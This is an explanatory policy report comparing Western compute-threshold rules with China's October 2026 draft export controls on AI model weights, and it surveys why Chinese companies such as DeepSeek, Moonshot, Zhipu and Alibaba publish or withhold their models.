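# China's approach to open-weight AI models and Western compute thresholds

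## What are open weights, and what did Western compute thresholds require of them?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. The training data and code may stay private. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and the Chinese government has encouraged them to do so. Governments in the United States and Europe have attached legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, often 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of these rules never limited the publication of weights, but some lawmakers and researchers have wanted to restrict it, which raises the question of whether a restriction would achieve anything if Chinese companies kept publishing.

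### What publication gives away

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, users type into a web page or send requests through a programming interface and get outputs back, without access to the weights, according to the US telecommunications agency NTIA. The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Publishing the weights gives up that control. Microsoft (2026), in a letter arguing that the United States needs a strong open ecosystem, says open weights let a start-up or a university inspect an advanced model, change it and run it on its own machines, without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices.

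Regulators worry about people changing the weights. Anyone who holds them can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples of their own choosing, for a tiny fraction of the original cost. A hospital can use fine-tuning to adapt a general model to medical notes, but a malicious user can also use it to remove the refusals that the developer built in. The developer will not find out because, as Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* points out, an open model runs on anyone's hardware, where its developer can't see it.

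The developer also cannot take the weights back. Deleting the files from a hosting site does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. If someone discovers a dangerous capability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

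C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

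Many recent models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many blocks. For these, N is the number of active parameters, the ones that do arithmetic on a given token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is by now a historical example but a convenient one. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

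6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about one-thirtieth of 10^26. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would overstate the figure eighteenfold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from the same year, has no inactive parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25. This is below the American threshold but well above the European threshold of 10^25.

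The formula covers only the main training run. Developers now do substantial further training afterwards, and lawmakers have to decide whether to count it. More fundamentally, compute is a proxy for what a model can do. NTIA lists the architecture, the training procedure and the type of data among the other factors that affect performance, and a developer who improves any of these gets a more capable model from the same number of operations.

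### The American executive order

The 10^26 figure entered American policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the department set its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to report their training activities and how they secured them, who possessed the weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

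None of this prohibited anyone from publishing model weights. The order required only a public consultation and a report to the president on open weights, and it cited both the benefits to innovation and the danger that users would remove safeguards. NTIA wrote the report in 2024, and according to Just Security, its recommendations favored openness.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares it with Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which expands voluntary government oversight of frontier models but does not require licensing. The White House has not published the resulting review framework, but according to a leak reported in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, it apparently excludes open-weight models.

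### California's two bills

California came much closer to regulating release. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that also, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, cost at least $100 million. The bill required developers to protect such a model against theft, write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down before training it. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* also barred developers from making a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm", a category that included mass-casualty weapons.

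Compute therefore determined which developers had to judge a model's risk, and they could lawfully release the model only if that judgement allowed it. The clause applied to closed models too, but it weighed more on open ones because it covered derivatives, meaning modified copies. A stranger's fine-tune counted as a separate model only if it cost at least $10 million and used enough compute, initially 3 × 10^25 operations according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. Anything below either threshold remained a derivative of the original, so a developer thinking of publishing had to consider what other people could do to the model on a modest budget. The drafters made one concession to open weights by exempting copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty.

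Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the total. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the law requires certain large developers to publish a framework for managing risk, be more open about how they define and assess catastrophic risks, and report certain safety incidents. These duties apply whether a developer publishes a covered model's weights or sells access to it. SB 53 drops the earlier bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases. It took effect on 1 January 2026, but a 2026 federal bill, summarised by EY, would override state laws on the development of AI models.

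### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act, law since 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and addresses open weights more explicitly than any of the American measures. Providers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, are exempt from this requirement, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

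The exemption does not apply above 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with that much compute poses "systemic risk", though the provider can contest this. Providers of open models above the threshold have the same duties as providers of closed ones: notifying the European Commission, testing the model (including by adversarial attack), reducing the risks found, reporting serious incidents and keeping the system secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, including Chinese companies.

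Publishing the weights of a model above the threshold remains lawful. The Commission can, as a last resort, order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would accomplish little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Any protection the Act offers for open models therefore has to come from testing before release.

### The rule that licensed closed weights only

The fifth measure is the one most easily mistaken for a ban on open release, because it really did put model weights under export control. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export-control office issued the AI Diffusion rule, most of which concerned chips. The part on weights appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). A company would have worked through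 it roughly like this:

1. Count the training operations. Below 10^26, the control did not apply.
2. Ask whether the weights were public. If so, the control did not apply, however large the model.
3. If the model was closed and above the line, compare it with the most advanced open-weight model in existence. A closed model less powerful than that one was free of the control as well.
4. For whatever was left, get a licence before sending the weights abroad, unless an exception applied.

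Licences would have been hard to get. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the requirement covered every destination, and officials would presume denial except for a short list of allies and partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The main exception let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries transfer their own weights, but not to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

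ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the exclusion in the third step, which it describes in terms of training operations, allowed the threshold to "float upwards" as developers published larger models. If somebody had released an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would have dropped out of the control the same day. Under that wording, the publisher could have been anyone, so a Chinese release could have loosened American controls on American models. This makes some sense, since there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. The bureau exempted open weights in the first place because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks.

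Companies never had to comply with the rule. The deadline was 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the new administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule, and it told its officials not to enforce it. GAO, Congress's audit office, pointed out in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in place. The Bureau formally repealed it only on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal also removed the classification for model weights.

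### Who wanted to limit release, and why

Other proposals could have restricted the publication of weights. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill in the US House of Representatives, would have given the government clearer power to control exports of AI systems. Posting weights on the internet makes them available abroad, so a licence requirement for exporting a model could become, in practice, a licence requirement for publishing it. Just Security wrote that the bill "could effectively prohibit" American developers from releasing open-weight models, though the bill itself banned nothing and the effect would have depended on how officials might have used the power. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the bill after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the military, had used one of Meta's Llama models. The bill never became law. Just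 Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes a 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley that would have banned exporting models to China or importing them from it, including open ones, regardless of the amount of compute involved.

Limits on releasing model weights that are triggered by training compute are less common than the debate might suggest. In a 2024 report for the US State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI recommended a legal ceiling on training compute and urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Among bills that passed a legislature, SB 1047 came closest to such a limit. It used a compute threshold to select which models it covered and a risk test to decide whether they could be released.

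The best argument for that design is that publication cannot be undone. When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter, cut off a customer or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can take precautions only before release, when the evidence is always incomplete because no test covers everything that strangers might do by fine-tuning. Built-in safeguards do not remove this risk, and Executive Order 14110 counted a model as dual-use even if its developer shipped it with protections against misuse.

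Compute is a practical basis for a threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas dangerous capabilities may appear only at the end of training or later. Training with 10^26 operations costs many millions of dollars, so a threshold at that level does not affect students and small companies. The largest models are also a reasonable place to look for capabilities that nobody has published yet, and releasing a model with such capabilities adds the most danger. Just Security argues that another open model may add little risk if comparable ones already exist, but a model that newly helps with designing biological weapons could add a lot.

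Compute thresholds are an imperfect measure of danger. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could leave the public falsely reassured, and asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks instead. The California Legislature later conceded part of this in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. DeepSeek-V3 performed near the top of the field with a thirtieth of the compute specified in the American threshold, which shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but each cut would cover more developers and weaken the claim that the burden falls only on a few rich ones.

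Just Security proposes replacing compute thresholds with an assessment of each model, with only vetted researchers getting access to the riskiest and the rest staying open. This is the right aim, but it requires somebody to examine a very large number of models, most of them harmless, and a compute threshold is one easy way to decide which to examine first. A threshold is much harder to defend as the only reason to forbid a release, even if no developer in China were ready to publish an equivalent model.

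## What do Chinese rules and draft laws say about releasing weights?

China has no dedicated AI law, and the official texts that mention open source mostly encourage it. But in October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export rules for the largest and most capable Chinese models, with the American threshold of 10^26 operations as one of the tests. A company would have to file with the commerce ministry before publishing such a model's weights, though the ministry promises to approve these filings more or less automatically.

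### The law in force

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The legislature has added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. The article directs the state to support innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision, and it places no detailed duties on companies.

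The main binding rules on chatbots, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs such a service may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Developers who offer no public service are exempt, so a developer that only posts weights for download appears to fall outside the measures.

China's commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies are banned from exporting or need a licence to export, and has revised it several times since 2001. Publishing weights also exports them, so China could use the catalogue to limit open release without waiting for an AI law.

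### Guidance from the standards committee

The AI Safety Governance Framework, written by the standards committee TC260, has no legal force, but it shows how official thinking about open source has changed. Version 1.0, SAC/TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), presents open source only as a benefit. Under supply-chain security, it recommends making AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms and developing chips, frameworks and software jointly. Elsewhere it lists the risk that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. Openly shared code offers some protection against this because a foreign supplier cannot take it back.

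Version 1.0 comes closest to describing a risk from open weights in a short item on reuse, which says that models other developers build on a foundation model will inherit its security flaws. The item does not mention open source. It concerns flaws that spread by accident, whereas Western regulators worry more about people deliberately removing safeguards.

TC260 did worry about misuse in general, including AI that helps non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But several of its remedies work only if the developer or service provider still controls the model, which is no longer true once someone else has downloaded the weights. For example, it advised developers to trace how AI systems are used, and service providers to keep a contractual right to cut off customers who misuse them.

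Two other items in version 1.0 foreshadow the 2026 rules. TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed "a certain threshold", without giving a number, and reminded companies that provide models abroad to comply with export controls.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, addressed the gap on misuse by recognising that criminals could train an open model into a malicious one. Western proposals to limit releases are based on the same danger, but TC260 did not conclude that releases should be limited. The framework is still guidance, so a company that publishes weights despite the warning breaks no rule.

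### The scholars' drafts

Two groups of academics have each drafted a complete AI law, hoping to influence the official one. Neither draft is before the legislature.

The Model AI Law, a draft led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has gone through several versions since 2023. It would require a permit to develop or provide AI for risky uses on a "negative list". The 2024 version would also reduce or waive the legal liability of people who provide AI free of charge and as open source, if they can show that their compliance system meets national standards and that they have taken safety measures. People who publish only some of the code needed for development would just have to explain clearly what it does and what risks it carries.

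The European exemption described earlier relieves open developers of paperwork before release. Reduced liability, by contrast, helps developers only after something has gone wrong, and only if they took precautions. It doesn't depend on training compute, so the publisher of a very large model could benefit as much as the publisher of a small one.

The other text, the AI Law (Scholars' Draft) of 2024, also favours open source. Both drafts show what some influential academics want, but companies cannot rely on either in court.

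### From closed-door talks to a draft

In 2026 the debate moved towards treating models differently according to their capability. In May the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed a three-tier system. From June, officials held closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, which included companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In a July speech, Xi Jinping spoke of both openness and control.

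The commerce ministry was already drafting a text. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, the drafting began in the first half of the year. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told the outlet that officials had kept adjusting some of the technical criteria for AI to keep up with the industry and had adopted many suggestions from companies.

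On 16 October the two ministries published the draft as MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026). It would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

The draft is much closer to the lightest restrictions that officials had discussed than to the strictest. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces. A Chinese company can therefore keep selling its best model's outputs to foreign customers, as long as it keeps control of the model.

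### Three tests for a large model

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, which Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine South Reviews, sets out as follows:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

A company needs a licence to export "restricted" technology. The draft also restricts models that provide a service and were trained on "important data", a legal category for data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. It prohibits exporting those trained on the more sensitive "core data". Both data rules apply to models of any size.

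The parameter and ranking tests do a lot of work that the compute test could not do alone. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count towards training compute, but Rong applies the parameter test to the total. Take an invented model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a tenth of 10^26, so the model would fall well below the compute threshold, but it would still meet the parameter test. A developer could avoid both tests by building a smaller, more efficient model, but the ranking test would apply if that model were good enough to enter the world's top ten. For efficient models like DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese draft is better designed than a rule based on compute alone.

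The ranking test has its own problems. A company can count a model's operations and parameters before release, but the model's world ranking depends on whose benchmark officials accept and what competitors released that month. A top-ten cutoff also covers ten models however dangerous or harmless they are. Because meeting one test is enough, a model that drops to fifteenth place stays restricted if it has more than 2 trillion parameters. The commerce ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which would help, but it has to act each time.

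### Three models under the draft

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 meets two of the tests. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world when Moonshot published the weights in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The draft still does not cover K3, because it excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers.

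DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the parameter threshold, but Rong counts it among the global top ten. Meeting one test is enough, so DeepSeek would need an export licence if the model were still private. But DeepSeek has posted the complete weights under the very permissive MIT licence on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so Rong concludes that the new rules will not restrict the model in practice.

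Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but it is closed and gets no such exemption. The commerce ministry spokesperson's explanations in CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) suggest that what Baidu could do with the model abroad depends on who would control the weights. Baidu could let foreign customers use the model through an app, a web page or a programming interface without an export licence. To run it on its own cloud servers overseas, Baidu would need a licence but could get an automatic one. Installing the model in a foreign customer's data centre would ordinarily require a full review. If Baidu published the weights to everybody, it would again need only an automatic licence, and afterwards the rules would no longer apply to the model.

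### Why a first release still needs a filing

The exemption for published weights covers only technology that has already entered the public domain. Before release, a new model's weights are still private and in China, and publishing them transfers them abroad, so a company can need a licence to do so. The ministry's spokesperson said that open-sourcing a restricted technology qualifies for an automatic licence, whereas technology that is already public needs no licence.

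Under China's technology trade regulations, a company exporting a restricted technology normally has to apply and get officials' provisional consent before it can sign a contract with the foreign recipient. An automatic licence is meant to remove the wait for officials to review the application. The spokesperson said companies could "basically" file and then export straight away. The same treatment applies to joint research using foreign resources and to Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, among other things.

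Each new model starts out private, so a company that publishes models often would have to file often. Major updates would probably require filing too, because a new version of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is just as large, and its weights are not yet public, even if anyone can download the old ones.

The licences will exist only once the revised catalogue takes effect. Until then, MOFCOM has imposed a registration duty, which applied from the day of the announcement and covers exports already under way. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or pass under foreign control, and the ministry can add further situations by notice. An open-weight licence fits the licensing case fairly naturally, since it lets people all over the world use the model. It fits the registration form less well, because the form asks for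 details of the recipient and the destination country, while an open release has no particular recipient and can go to any country.

Companies decide for themselves whether a technology falls under the duty. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October, a week after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without trouble and then open-sourced their technology and licensed it overseas. The outlet was arguing that China had not closed its doors, and it did not name the models or say how long officials took. The report is still evidence that registration did not stop open releases in the first week, but it does not show how the ministry would treat a model that worried it.

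The main uncertainty about the draft is whether officials could use the filing requirement to block releases. Filing gives them advance notice of every major release, which they did not have before, and a way to object. If they later wanted to hold a model back, they could stop granting automatic licences for open-sourcing and review each application properly. Companies would already be used to filing. For now, the ministry has promised the opposite, and according to Yuyuan Tantian, companies are more concerned with whether clearer operating instructions will follow.

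### What the draft is meant to prevent

The draft is stricter with a company that transfers a closed model to one foreign customer than with a company that publishes the same model for anyone to download. This would make little sense if the aim were to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, because they can download a published model as easily as anyone else.

The draft makes more sense as a way to protect Chinese ownership. Rong traces it partly to the case of Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities investigated the deal and prohibited it in April 2026. The sale would have given Meta exclusive control of the technology, whereas nobody gains exclusive control of an open-weight model, and its Chinese developer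 can keep using and improving it.

The ministry also gives safety reasons, which are convincing for some technologies. Its spokesperson said that AI that autonomously writes and mutates malicious code could help attackers get into critical infrastructure, and the draft prohibits exporting that technology. The promised automatic licence appears not to help here, because a prohibited export cannot be licensed. A Chinese company that published such a tool for the first time would presumably be breaking the rules. So the draft does contain something like a release limit, but it depends on what the technology does or what data went into it, not on the 10^26 threshold.

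Yuyuan Tantian also defends leaving large models open. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangerous behaviour takes far less computing power, so publishing the weights allows many more researchers and governments to look for problems. This is a real advantage, but the argument is weaker because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

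### The draft beside two Western measures

The Chinese draft would require publishers to file before a first release, whereas the US AI Diffusion rule did not cover public weights. The main items on the interim registration form are the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. Test results are not among them, so the filing does not serve as a safety check. Of the three jurisdictions, only the European Union requires the publisher of a very large open-weight model to test it for serious risks.

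| | China's draft export catalogue (October 2026) | US AI Diffusion rule (January 2025, never enforced, since repealed) | EU AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten position; any one is enough | 10^26 operations, if the model was also more powerful than the best open-weight model | 10^25 operations |
| Main duty | Get a licence before transferring the model's core technology abroad; register until the revised catalogue takes effect | Get a licence before sending closed weights abroad | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure |
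| Open weights | Automatic licence for a first release; no duty once the weights are public | No duty | Publication is lawful, with the same main duties as for closed models |

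## Why do Chinese companies release weights, and which models do they hold back?

The October draft would leave the decision to publish a large model mostly to the company that made it, and the leading companies have made different choices. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) publish their strongest models. Alibaba has gone back and forth, and ByteDance keeps its flagship closed. The government encourages open release and benefits from it, but when companies change their approach to releasing models, they follow their business interests more closely than official policy.

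### What each company publishes

DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, licensed its models more permissively as they improved. The licence for V3, from December 2024, restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it. It used the same licence for V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in April 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek V4* (2026). In August, DeepSeek at first offered an updated V4-Pro only through its paid API, but it later released the weights, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026).

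Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but its leaders reconsidered after seeing the attention that DeepSeek received for R1. In July 2025 Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, and it has since published the larger GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2.

Moonshot also started out closed. Its first Kimi model attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later generations, according to the technology blog Interconnected. Moonshot now sells a new model through its own services for a week or two before publishing the weights. Kimi K3 went on sale on 16 July 2026, and the weights came out on 27 July. K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, and its weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

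In eighteen months the largest Chinese open-weight model grew from 671 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion, going by the figures in Meinhardt and colleagues and in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*:

| Model | Developer | Launch | Total parameters (active) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT |
| Qwen3, largest version | Alibaba | April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0, about as permissive as MIT |
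| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | MIT, but very large businesses must display the model's name |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | MIT |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large hosting businesses |

Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models, including versions small enough for a phone, but has often kept the best one closed. It sold access to Qwen3-Max only through its programming interface. In January 2026, Chinese media reported a dispute between Alibaba's technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and management, which cared more about revenue from the interface, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Alibaba then kept the most powerful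 Qwen 3.6 model closed too. It went back to publishing its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8, while asking outside companies that host them for a share of revenue, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In November, Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

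Baidu also moved from closed models to open ones and back. Its chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, but the newer Ernie 5.0 is closed. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has worked on open models too, but it has never released the weights of Doubao, its main model family.

### Downloads and derivatives

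Nobody can count the copies of a model that run on private machines, so the best public figures come from Hugging Face. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63% of new derivatives on the site were based on Chinese models. By March 2026, Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives, according to a US congressional advisory commission cited by Cheung and Wang.

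These numbers mostly reflect small models that people can run cheaply, so they are weak evidence of how many businesses rely on models as large as Kimi K3. Developers also earn nothing from a download.

### Why they give models away

The best-documented motive for releasing weights is a shortage of chips. Every customer request takes computing power, and Chinese start-ups do not have enough. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It had also run short earlier in the year. After K2.5 launched, some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority access, CnTechPost reported in *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

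Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those customers on their own chips. Willison reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that on the day K3's weights came out, seven providers were already offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that opening the weights makes available computing capacity that others have paid for. This is Chan's inference, since Moonshot did not answer the magazine's questions, but it fits the company's behaviour well.

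DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently told investors in May 2026 that China has 5% of America's computing power and is two years behind as a result. The remarks come from a leaked document that the newsletter The Low Down described as "claiming to be" the transcript of the meeting. Fan and Li (2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round days after the remarks went viral, which suggests it took the leak seriously. The four largest US technology companies also invested far more in AI in 2025, at least $350 billion compared with less than $40 billion by their Chinese counterparts.

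A shortage of chips explains why a company would let others run its model, but not why it would let them do so for free when it could license the weights privately to a few cloud companies. Part of the reason is publicity. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that R1 had shown how a company could become famous by publishing its model and still earn something from its interface, and that a company had to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". Moonshot was almost unknown in the United States until programmers started using its open models. Webster adds that the attention helps start-ups find investors and staff, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that researchers gain standing among their peers by publishing.

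Zhipu also cites foreign customers' distrust as a reason for releasing weights. Li said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API" (programming interface). A bank that would never send its documents to a server run by a Chinese company can run GLM on its own machines or rent it from an American cloud provider. Foreign sales matter because text-based AI earns little inside China and a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' report on a Shanghai conference, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

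Analysts often add that outsiders improve the models. Cheung and Wang argue that China makes up for its lack of hardware by letting developers worldwide work on its software. The evidence for this is weaker. Qwen's derivatives show that many people adapt the models, but not how much of that work Alibaba uses in its next release. The benefit is probably smallest for the biggest models, because few people can afford to run them, let alone retrain them.

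Open weights may also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips and its programming platform, CUDA, so a rival chip is of little use until engineers adapt popular models to it. Once the weights are public, any chipmaker can do this without negotiating with the developer. DeepSeek said in August 2025 that it had used a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day of its release in spring 2026, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips.

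This is more clearly a benefit to the country than a reason for an individual company to publish. Developers still prefer Nvidia where they can get it. Graylin and colleagues report that frontier training relies largely on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and that practitioners consider Huawei's chips about two generations behind. DeepSeek, which designs its models with domestic chips in mind, is the most likely exception.

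### Open weights with a bill attached

Releasing weights also costs developers revenue, because any cloud company can sell access to an MIT-licensed model and keep the money. Moonshot tries to recover some of that revenue through its licence for K3. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A business that uses K3 only for its own staff pays nothing.

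The $20 million threshold is low enough to cover almost every cloud platform that resells models, as Interconnected points out. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, though it had no deal with any of them at the time. Some smaller platforms have reportedly agreed to share revenue.

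K3 is still an open-weight model, but few organisations own the hardware to run it, so most users will get it from a hosting company that needs Moonshot's permission. For them, K3 is not much freer than a closed model offered by several clouds. Willison credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

Moonshot's licence requires a contract, which has the side effect of making the company's largest American distributors easier to regulate. American officials might struggle in court to stop people downloading a file, but they have well-established powers over contracts with foreign companies.

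### Filtering before release

Before publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to make it worse at hacking. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general programming data, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%.

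This type of safeguard suits open weights better than training the model to refuse. Fine-tuning can remove refusals because the model still has the underlying skill, but if the model never learned the skill, an attacker has to find the right data and teach it.

But the effect was modest. The previous model scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so the published version kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement. Exploiting a flaw depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so filtering the later data could not remove what K3 had already learned.

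Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so it permits a large jump over Moonshot's previous model as long as some other model is better. If closed American models count, each advance they make allows Moonshot to release something more dangerous. Still, Moonshot accepted a lower score on a capability that some customers want. The draft export rules, which would ban exporting AI that writes malware, had come out only a week earlier, so Moonshot had presumably already chosen its training data.

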